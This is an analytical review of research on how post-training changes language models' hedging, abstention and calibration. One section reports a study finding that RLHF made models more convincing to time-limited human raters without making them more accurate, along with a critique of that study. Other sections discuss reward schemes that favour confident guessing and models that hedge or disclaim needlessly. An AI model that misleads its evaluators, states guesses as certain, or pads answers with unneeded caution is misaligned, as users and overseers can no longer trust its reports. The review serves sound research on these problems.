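Both methods lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error on all six sets. PPO-C did especially well on CommonsenseQA, cutting the error from 0.173 to 0.046 while accuracy stayed around 77%. The models also remained about as good in conversation. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn answers scored out of ten, PPO-M scored 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87, compared with 8.00 for ordinary PPO and 7.34 for the SFT model.

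The corrected models were much less successful at telling right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness. For Llama3-8B's direct answers, the corrected models' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.61. PPO-C improved greatly on CommonsenseQA, but its AUC there was almost unchanged at 0.58. The corrections seem to have done more to lower confidence overall than to align it with correctness.

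The team also added PPO-M's loss to DPO, with better results in this respect. On TruthfulQA, the ECE of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B fell from 0.291 to 0.104, and its AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.62. Training on the same data without the confidence terms reduced the ECE to 0.212, so part of the drop came from the additional examples.

### Rewards for right answers

A reward model's taste plays no part in RLVR's automatic checks, but these can still discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know.

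Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* about the tests that developers use to compare models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They compare this to a student guessing in an exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

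Suppose a wrong answer costs *k* points instead. The expected score of a guess is then *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is greater than zero only if:

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, one sets *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of one point, 75% needs three, and 90% needs nine. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as two, but by its own formula a penalty of two gives a threshold of about 67%.)

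Two hypothetical models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets six of them right.

| Scoring | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost nothing | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong answers cost three points | 70 | 4 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a graded scale, but its rubric might still rank an abstention below a fair answer with made-up details. They propose including the penalty and the threshold in each question's instructions, so that the model has a rule for when to answer. The argument later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

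A benchmark affects training indirectly, through developers who keep the changes that raise their models' scores. In RLVR, the same marks are the reward, so the arithmetic applies to every training question.

But when the reward depends only on correctness, hedging, unlike abstaining, doesn't lower the model's expected score. "I think it's Yamoussoukro" and "The capital is Yamoussoukro" both earn a point, while "I think it's Abidjan" and "The capital is Abidjan" both earn none. For a given answer, Δ*r* is zero, so the odds of hedging don't change. Kalai and colleagues' argument therefore explains why models guess, but not why they drop "I think" from their guesses.

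Hedging can still change as a side effect. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times and gets it right 50 times, hedging 10 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. If training eliminates the wrong answers and leaves the rest as they were, the hedged share falls from 40% to 20%, even though the reward didn't depend on hedging. But if the checking program fails to recognise "either Yamoussoukro or, less likely, Abidjan" as an answer, hedging does lower the reward.

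### Training on problems without an answer

Experiments support the prediction about abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. A right answer earned one point and anything else earned zero. Every problem came with the instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

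To test abstention, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a number needed for the calculation. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 87% of the changes had worked. The final test used 246 altered problems that people had verified. The researchers also used factual questions that nobody can answer, such as "where are all aliens located?"

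Abstention dropped in all four models after standard training, in some cases by more than 80%. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for standard training and the second is for training with the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Abstained on altered problems | Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on school mathematics |
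|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The three larger models learned to abstain, including on factual questions, although they were trained only on math problems. The smallest model barely learned to abstain. Accuracy fell most on problems from a 2023 mathematics competition, by 3 to 10 percentage points.

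These results concern questions that have no answer, rather than answerable questions that are too hard for the model. In both kinds of training, "I don't know" earned no reward on a hard but solvable problem. The new examples could still encourage some abstention on such problems, because a model can't always distinguish them from unsolvable ones. If *u* is its estimated probability that a problem has no solution, and *p* is its chance of solving the problem if there is one, the expected reward is *u* for abstaining and (1 − *u*)*p* for answering. Abstaining is therefore better when *u* exceeds 41% if *p* is 70%, or 20% if *p* is 25%. Such abstentions might account for some of the lost accuracy on competition problems, though Shi and colleagues' accuracy figures don't separate them from wrong answers.

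### When the reward model can't check the answer

A reward model that can't tell whether an answer is right can reward only how convincing it seems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report that ordinary RLHF unintentionally made models more convincing but no better at their tasks. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct. According to a summary of the results, the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs as right rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

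Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training was ordinary. When they reran one of the story-based experiments, their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the assistant usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model couldn't recognise the right answer either, because it was given only the question, the two options and the assistant's argument, with none of the story.

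Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with full stories for both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy. But even with the shortened stories, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model or prompt must also have contributed to the original result.

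The critique is limited because Chandna and colleagues reran only one setting and didn't repeat the tests with people. They found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they didn't rerun that training. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since human raters often lack the full text too, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

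The original experiment with stories is therefore weak evidence about typical RLHF, but it is a useful extreme case. If right and wrong answers score the same, the factor *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> can't favour the right ones, so training rewards only presentation. With the full story available, the assistant could raise its score by being right. Most preference data probably lies between these extremes, because raters can check some claims but not others. The pressure to sound sure should be strongest on questions where raters and reward models are worst at spotting mistakes, and those are often where a hedge would help readers most.

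## When does post-training add hedges instead of removing them?

Post-training adds hedges when the example answers, the raters or the developer's written rules favour caution. Reinforcement learning can amplify a preference in either direction. If raters in the last section's example had picked the hedged answer 54.5% of the time instead of 45.5%, training would have multiplied the odds of a hedge by about six instead of dividing them by six. A model that hedged 10% of its answers before training would have ended up hedging about 40%.

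### InstructGPT and the pumpkin

OpenAI seems to have met this problem in 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes said a simple question had no single answer and listed several possibilities, even when one answer was fairly clear. When asked, for example, what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight and its distance from the pumpkin. It mentioned only at the end that the cannonball might obliterate the pumpkin, which the researchers considered the likely result.

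GPT-3, the base model, replied that the cannonball would bounce off the pumpkin because pumpkins are strong magnets. In this case, post-training made the answer more hedged and much more accurate. But Ouyang and colleagues chose the question to illustrate the problem, gave GPT-3 no question-and-answer format to follow, and didn't count how often either model hedged.

The researchers suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame, because they had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Labellers may therefore have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned this preference from them. The researchers didn't test this explanation, which would have required training a second reward model on ratings made without that instruction. A bias towards vague answers in the reward model, which Bharadwaj and colleagues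 found in later models, could have had a similar effect.

Although InstructGPT's caution was misplaced on the pumpkin question, the same training may have helped on harder ones. On TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, the researchers instructed the models to answer "I have no comment" when uncertain. InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more prone to confident falsehoods.

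These results are too old to describe current assistants, but they show that RLHF doesn't inherently add or remove hedges, since OpenAI's instructions favoured humility while raters in the public datasets slightly disfavoured hedges.

### Doubt, disclaimers and neutrality

An assistant may hedge because it is unsure of a fact, because the topic is sensitive, or because people disagree about the question. Different training signals produce these hedges. The table illustrates this with invented examples.

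| Reason for the hedge | Example | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about a fact | "I think the capital is Yamoussoukro." | Examples or rewards that favour admitting doubt when the model lacks the answer |
| Safety or liability | "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, but please ask your doctor." | Examples, ratings and rules for topics such as medicine and law |
| Neutrality on a contested question | "Whether remote work is better depends on your priorities." | Ratings and rules that favour balanced answers |

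A hedge is evidence of what a model knows only when it expresses doubt about a fact. A model can be almost certain that ibuprofen irritates the stomach and still tell the user to ask a doctor, because training has tied that advice to the topic. Learning more about medicine wouldn't remove the disclaimer. More knowledge also wouldn't settle the question about remote work if people disagree about values.

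InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin reads like doubt about a fact, but if labellers rewarded a humble tone on every question, the model may have learned that tone regardless of its own uncertainty. Researchers can test this by comparing questions on the same topic. If the model hedges more on those where its repeated answers disagree, its hedges carry some information about its uncertainty. If it hedges equally often either way, the topic or a general habit is the likelier cause.

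Lists of hedging phrases usually don't distinguish between different uses of the same phrase. "May", for example, can express doubt about a date, introduce a side effect or soften a political claim. Lin and colleagues found certain stylistic words more often in assistants, and some of these, such as "Remember" and "sorry", probably come from disclaimers and refusals.

### When hedging is the safest policy

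A penalty for false claims can teach a model to hedge nearly everything if hedges escape the penalty. Let *s* be the number of points a hedge saves when a claim is false, and *d* the number it costs when the claim is true. If the claim has probability *p* of being true, a hedge saves (1 − *p*)*s* points on average and costs *pd*. A plain statement is therefore the better choice only if:

$$p > \frac{s}{s+d}$$

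Suppose a false claim loses three points when the model states it plainly and one point when it hedges, so *s* is 2.

| Cost of hedging a true claim (*d*) | Plain statements pay above |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 67% confidence |
| 0.2 points | 91% confidence |
| 0 points | Never |

When training doesn't penalize hedging true claims, a model benefits from hedging every claim that might be false. Even with a penalty, a model may hedge everything if it can't tell which claims are doubtful. For example, if 85% of its claims are true, it can't tell which ones, and the threshold for stating a claim without a hedge is 91%, its best policy is to hedge them all. It would hedge even the claim that Paris is the capital of France, so readers couldn't use its hedges to identify the doubtful claims.

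Kalai and colleagues argue that marking answers only as right or wrong discourages hedging. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) agrees, but argues that penalties for wrong answers are also too crude because they don't account for whether a model that is unsure of its answer puts its remaining probability on other wrong answers or on "I don't know".

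### A price on hedges in image captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes an attempt to stop this kind of evasion in a model that writes long descriptions of images. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct on captions, then trained it with reinforcement learning, during which it wrote eight captions for each of 10,000 images. A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, compared each caption with a reference caption, checked the differences against the image and listed the errors, which lowered the reward.

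A caption that says "red or orange" is harder to fault than one that says "red". The researchers therefore told the judge to count such a phrase as an error when the image clearly showed the colour, but to allow it when the image was ambiguous. They also discounted the reward for captions with too many hedges:

$$R' = R \times e^{-c\,\max(0,\;n - n_{\text{free}})}$$

*R* is the reward before the discount, *n* is the number of hedges in the caption, and *n*<sub>free</sub> is the number allowed without a discount, which is one for every full 90 words. The researchers set *c* to 0.1. A 270-word caption is allowed three hedges, so if it has eight, it has five too many and its reward is multiplied by *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.61. A reward of 0.80 would fall to 0.49.

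The trained model used 0.89 hedges per 100 words with the discount, compared with 1.75 when trained without it. The discount allowed one hedge per 90 words without penalty, or about 1.1 per 100, so the average ended up just below that limit. Both figures come from models after reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether hedging rose during training without the discount.

Halving the hedges had little effect on accuracy on 160 test images. The model made 1.52 false claims per caption with the discount and 1.60 without it, and it left out slightly more facts (0.80 per caption instead of 0.76). If the missing hedges had mostly covered wrong guesses that the model now stated plainly, false claims should have risen. On a larger validation set, however, the model's captions averaged 0.68 more errors than the reference captions, up from 0.52.

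Unlike the judge's assessment, the discount also doesn't depend on the image, so it is the same for eight justified hedges about a blurred photograph as for eight evasive ones about a sharp photograph. It counts words such as "approximately", even though they can make a description more accurate. The researchers warn that a model may still learn to hedge in ways their list doesn't cover.

A model can also avoid errors by leaving things out, a form of caution that counting hedges would not detect. When the judge gave each caption a single overall score instead of listing errors, training made the captions much shorter. They contained fewer false claims but left out more of what was in the image. The prompt for these scores instructed the judge to penalise needless hedging, which may have made it easier for the model to omit details than to hedge them.

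### What developers ask for

Developers now write down when they want their models to be cautious. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI (2024) published the first draft, it said it intended researchers and data labellers to use the document when creating data for RLHF. A written rule can therefore influence the model through the labellers' choices, as the instruction about humility may have done in InstructGPT.

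The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has separate rules for doubt, disclaimers and neutrality, which Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as "Express uncertainty", "Provide information without giving regulated advice" and "Assume an objective point of view". The first is only a guideline, but OpenAI sets the rule on regulated advice at developer level, so a user's request alone shouldn't override it. If a user asks for no qualifiers, the model might therefore drop "I think" but still advise seeing a doctor.

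OpenAI updated the document on August 18, 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Hedging is a poor response to a false premise, as another of InstructGPT's answers shows. When Ouyang and colleagues asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that there was no clear answer and described what "some experts" believed. It noted a lack of scientific evidence but never said that eating socks isn't important.

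*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, and the company uses it in training. The document's account of honesty includes being "calibrated", as Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. But Anthropic also rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability.

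Anthropic is concerned that training Claude to follow a cautious rule could do more than add annoying disclaimers. For example, if Claude learned to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to care more about covering itself than about helping people, and act that way elsewhere too. This is Anthropic's current understanding of training, not an experimental result. Puri and Prakash did find a similar effect in reward models, where a preference learned from medical advice carried over to law and sport.

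Written rules show what a company wants, but its models may not follow them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response on a scale from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. These overall rates are weak evidence about hedging, and with fewer than three prompts per point on average, the test is too small to measure how often a model expresses too much or too little doubt.

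Anthropic has a similar evaluation of how closely Claude follows its constitution. According to an independent summary of *Claude's Constitution*, its honesty section covers both calibration and avoiding "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to avoid controversy. A model could improve on one while getting worse on the other, and a single honesty score might not show this.

### What happens when users demand a straight answer

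Some of an assistant's hedges disappear when a user asks for a direct answer. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a secondary-school student's first paper, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, measured this in GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The student wrote 50 factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and 50 subjective ones, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each model answered every question three times, once with an invitation to share caveats and nuances, once with nothing added, and once with the demand "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me."

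GPT-4o-mini rated the 900 responses from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (excessive hedging). The table gives the averages.

| Prompt | Factual questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to add caveats | 0.81 | 2.38 |
| Question only | 0.07 | 1.59 |
| Demand for a straight answer | 0.00 | 0.43 |

The paper emphasises the fall from 2.38 to 0.43, but part of that difference comes from the invitation, which added hedges. Compared with the question alone, the demand still lowered the score substantially, from 1.59 to 0.43. This suggests that much of the hedging on subjective questions is a default that users can switch off.

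The student also concludes from averages over all three prompts that Claude was the most cautious model by default. But when given the question alone, the models scored almost the same, with 0.89 for Claude and 0.80 for each of the others. Claude stood out mainly when the prompt invited caveats, scoring 1.99 compared with 1.53 for Gemini and 1.26 for GPT-4o-mini.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Each model answered each version of a question only once, and all three were small, inexpensive models. A person who rated 100 of the responses matched GPT-4o-mini's score exactly in 67% of cases, though 92% were within one point. The prompts also include an explicit instruction against hedging ("no maybes, no qualifiers"), although the student says they avoid such instructions. The experiment therefore shows that the models follow orders about tone, but it is weaker evidence about the effect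 of a demanding manner.

The study also can't show where the default came from, because the student tested no base models. A hedge can be meaningful even if a user can remove it. A doctor told to answer without qualifiers might leave out real doubts, and the student didn't check whether the direct answers were correct. When asked whether it is ethical to eat meat, Claude followed the instruction to answer directly and said that it wasn't, but then added that leaving out the qualifiers had been misleading.

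### Why the same assistant does both

It is easier to attach caution to a topic than to the model's uncertainty, because a rater or developer can tell from the prompt that a question concerns medicine or politics, but not whether the model knows the capital of Côte d'Ivoire. Rules and ratings can add disclaimers to every medical answer while the general preference for directness removes "I think" from factual ones. The assistant then hedges too little on facts and too much on sensitive or contested questions.

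The available figures fit this account but don't prove it. In the student's experiment, models given only the question hardly hedged on facts but hedged noticeably on subjective questions. The facts were easy and called for few hedges, but the assistants that Zhou and colleagues tested also rarely used markers on harder exam questions when the prompt contained only the question. It is easier to fault a model for giving a wrong date without a hedge than for giving a balanced answer about eating meat, because whether the balanced answer is too cautious depends on what one wants from an assistant.

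An overall hedge rate can hide both problems. Suppose an assistant answers 100 factual questions, gets 20 wrong and hedges two of its answers. It also answers 100 questions about health and politics and hedges 80 of those. Its overall hedge rate of 41% looks cautious, yet at least 18 of its wrong answers came without a warning. If the developer then removes half of the hedges on health and politics, the rate drops to 21%. The assistant would appear far more confident, although its factual answers, including the unmarked errors, were the same.

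## What does post-training do to the model's internal confidence?

Post-training usually makes a model more confident in its answers than its accuracy justifies. Preference training and reinforcement learning seem to cause most of this overconfidence, while the evidence on SFT is mixed.

Post-training's effect on internal confidence matters because a model's hedges can reflect only the uncertainty that the model still represents. Suppose a base model, asked for the capital of Côte d'Ivoire, assigns a probability of 0.7 to Yamoussoukro and 0.3 to Abidjan. If post-training leaves those probabilities unchanged, "I think it's Yamoussoukro" would express the assistant's doubt. If post-training has moved them to 0.98 and 0.02, the faithful answer is a plain statement. Teaching that assistant to hedge wouldn't help unless the model still represents the doubt in some other way.

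### Early results on multiple-choice questions

The best-known comparison comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU before and after post-training, and took the probability the model gave each answer letter as its confidence in that answer. The base model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the error rose to 0.074.

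A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that RLHF-trained models were poorly calibrated, and that simply raising the temperature to 2.5 corrected most of the problem. Raising the temperature moves the options' probabilities closer together. For example, if a model gives the top one of four options 95% and splits the rest evenly, a temperature of 2.5 lowers that 95% to 63%.

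Changing the temperature never changes how the model ranks the options. If changing it repairs calibration, RLHF must have mostly exaggerated the differences between their probabilities, which still contain useful information about the model's uncertainty. But both results come from older models choosing a single answer letter, and most questions to an assistant have no list of options.

### Why base models are calibrated

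In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a team at Apple measured confidence in free-text answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

They also explain why a model that only learns to predict tokens should be calibrated in this sense. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's samples agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its training loss by making every wording of the majority answer a little less likely. If *c* is the model's confidence and *a* its accuracy, the part of the loss that depends on this choice is:

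$$L(c) = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

When *a* is 0.6, the loss is 0.696 at a confidence of 0.7 and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at a confidence of 0.6. The team proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

The rest of the explanation assumes that, during pretraining, a model makes any improvement that is easy to learn. To make this one, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, before the wording of its answer is determined. It must therefore be able to predict from the question alone how often it will give each answer. The team tested this on school mathematics problems by training small add-ons to predict the answers of Qwen2.5 base models. The models whose answers were harder to predict also tended to be worse calibrated.

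The wider results fit the theory. The team ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. A small model can be calibrated without knowing much, as long as its sampled answers differ when it is likely to be wrong.

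The argument doesn't apply to DPO, whose loss keeps falling as the margin between the chosen and rejected answers grows. Neither this loss nor the rewards in RLHF and RLVR keep the model's confidence from rising past its accuracy. A model trained in these ways could still be calibrated, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

SFT keeps the next-token loss, so it can preserve calibration. In the team's Mistral-7B results, the DPO version was clearly worse calibrated than the base and SFT versions. This matches the theory, but the results cover only one family of models.

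The theory also suggests that SFT can remove hedges without removing uncertainty. If a model perfectly imitated writers who never hedge, each of its answers would sound confident, but sampling it repeatedly on a question it was unsure about would still produce conflicting answers.

### When models reason first

Base models lose their calibration on mathematics problems and become underconfident when they write out their reasoning before answering, because the majority answer is nearly always right even when its majority is small. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 contain slips that lead to different wrong answers. The model's confidence is 60%, but its majority answer on problems like this may be right almost every time.

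The theory predicts some miscalibration here, because a model usually can't tell what answer it will reach before it starts reasoning. The same base models were well calibrated on these problems when they answered immediately.

Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on school problems but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones, so post-training doesn't make models overconfident on every task.

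### Confident errors in Tülu 3

The Apple team's comparison ends with DPO. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, also followed Tülu 3 through its last stage, RLVR. They put 22,267 factual questions to each checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model and always took the most likely token. For an answer of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, they defined confidence as the geometric mean:

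$$\bar p = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

They then counted the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The counts of correct answers below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Checkpoint | Right, confidence at least 0.95 | Wrong, confidence at least 0.95 | Wrong share of these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,450 | 63 | 4% |
| SFT | 2,950 | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 4,740 | 621 | 12% |
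| RLVR | 5,480 | 852 | 13% |

The post-trained assistant made more than 13 times as many high-confidence errors as the base model. Much of that increase occurred simply because it gave about four times as many high-confidence answers, most of which were right. But the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong also roughly tripled.

A calibrated model should be wrong on no more than 5% of the answers to which it assigns at least 95% confidence. The base model meets this standard, but the later checkpoints don't. The comparison is rough because the geometric mean of the token probabilities is higher than the probability of the whole answer. For example, a three-token answer with a mean of 0.95 has a probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86.

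The choice of first token also narrowed at every stage. The base model's entropy was equivalent to an even choice among about 38 tokens, compared with 17 after SFT, nine after DPO and seven after RLVR. Some of this narrowing probably reflects format, since a base model spreads probability more evenly across openings such as a name, "The" or a line break.

### Does SFT make models overconfident?

The two papers measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about SFT. The Apple team measured agreement over meanings and found that calibration largely survived SFT, while Huang and colleagues measured the probability of exact strings and found four times as many confident errors. An invented example shows how SFT can change one measure without changing the other.

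| Answer | Probability before SFT | Probability after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| "Yamoussoukro" | 40% | 70% |
| "It's Yamoussoukro" | 30% | 0% |
| "Abidjan" | 20% | 30% |
| "It's Abidjan" | 10% | 0% |

After SFT taught this model to answer with just the name, the probability of its most likely string rose from 40% to 70%, but its confidence that the capital is Yamoussoukro stayed at 70%.

SFT can also lower string probabilities by making answers longer. Huang and colleagues tested a Mistral-7B series in which the SFT model answered in full sentences. The number of wrong answers with a string probability of at least 0.95 fell from 186 in the base model to 13 in the SFT model, and correct answers at or above that threshold almost disappeared too. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 compared with 1,341.

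Higher probabilities are miscalibrated only if accuracy doesn't rise to match. A model that has become better at recalling capitals, for example, should also be more confident in its answers. In Tülu 3, the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong doubled after SFT, which suggests that accuracy didn't fully rise to match confidence. This result covers only the model's most confident answers, so it doesn't measure overall calibration.

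The findings on DPO are more consistent across papers. In the Mistral-7B series, the number of errors made with confidence of 0.95 or above rose from 13 after SFT to 655 after DPO. Shorter answers can't explain the increase, because the DPO model's answers were about three times as long.

### Tables that disagree

The exact figures in *The Alignment Paradox*, a preprint, should be treated with caution because they are inconsistent across its tables. Mistral-7B's confident errors rise from 97 to 1,366 in the main comparison of base and tuned models, but from 63 to 1,630 in a test of chat templates. The Llama 3.1 8B base model makes 63, 38 or 23 such errors, depending on the table. Different prompts might explain some of these gaps.

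The conflict over accuracy matters more. In the main comparison, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training. In the breakdown by dataset, it rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on one set of questions and from 45.1% to 59.6% on the other. Some of the extra confidence was justified if accuracy rose, but none of it was if accuracy fell.

Confident errors are more common after post-training in every version of the comparison, so the increase is believable. The headline claim that they become 10 to 35 times as common is much less certain.

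### The training or the chat format?

Huang and colleagues also tested tuned models without the chat template (the markers around each turn) to find out how much it contributes. The table shows errors at 0.95 or above.

| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template | Share of the increase that remains without the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
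| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

The researchers conclude that changes to the model itself account for most of the increase. Their numbers don't support this, since removing the template eliminates half or more of the increase in two of the models and nearly half in the third. The prompts also differed somewhat. In the published examples, the base models received an instruction and two solved questions, while the tuned models without the template received only the new question.

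Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran a cleaner version of this test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave the base and tuned models the same plain-text MMLU questions, then repeated the questions to the tuned models in the chat template. They computed the ECE from the probabilities of all four options.

| Model | Base | Tuned, without template | Tuned, with template |
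|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, post-training caused more than 80% of the increase in calibration error, and the template caused the rest. Average accuracy rose only from 68% to 73%, which is too little to justify the extra confidence. The size of the effect varies widely between developers' recipes, from less than a doubling in the larger Llama model to a nearly sevenfold rise in the smaller Gemma model.

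The template may matter more in the study by Huang and colleagues because their questions had no answer options. When a model writes its own answer, adding the template can change the wording and therefore the probability of the string. The wording can vary little when the model only has to choose between A, B, C and D.

### Traces of doubt inside the model

Even when the output probabilities are extreme, the model's internal activations may contain signs of uncertainty. Huang and colleagues trained probes on these activations to separate 2,000 right answers from 2,000 wrong ones, all with a confidence of at least 0.95.

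The probes reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.80, depending on the layer, on a version of Mistral-7B after ten passes of DPO (0.5 would be guessing). They did nearly the same, 0.74 to 0.81, on the model the paper labels as base. It isn't clear which answers the paper used for that model, since the main comparison found only 97 confident errors in the base version.

A model may carry some sign that its answer is doubtful even when it lacks the right answer, and that sign is all that "I'm not sure" requires. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong on questions about obscure subjects, the first token of the right answer typically ranked 42nd among its options. But a probe can also succeed by learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, so its success doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe relies on.

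To see where in the network the confidence appears, the researchers also converted the activations at each layer into scores for the possible next tokens. In Mistral-7B, the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores through most of the network, then moved more than four points apart in the last few layers. A gap of four points makes one token about 55 times as likely as the other. Confident right answers showed much the same pattern, so a late jump in confidence doesn't identify an error.

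Huang and colleagues also tried to detect confident errors from the models' outputs, with less success. Among answers with a probability of 0.95 or above, agreement across ten samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for a Qwen model. This is a hard test, because answers with such high probabilities rarely vary between samples. The spread of probabilities in the final layer did better, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.73.

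### A limit on DPO margins

Huang and colleagues propose to limit overconfidence by capping the margin *m* in the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\min(m,\,M_{\max})}}, \qquad M_{\max} = 3.8\,e^{-H/\ln|V|}$$

*H* is the entropy of the starting model's predictions, and |*V*| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once the margin reaches the cap, widening it no longer lowers the loss, so that pair of answers stops changing the model. The cap is 3.8 when the starting model is certain and falls to about 1.4 when it assigns every token the same probability. Training therefore stops sooner on questions where the starting model was unsure.

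The researchers trained a tuned Mistral-7B with and without the cap for up to ten passes through the preference data.

| Passes | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, capped DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

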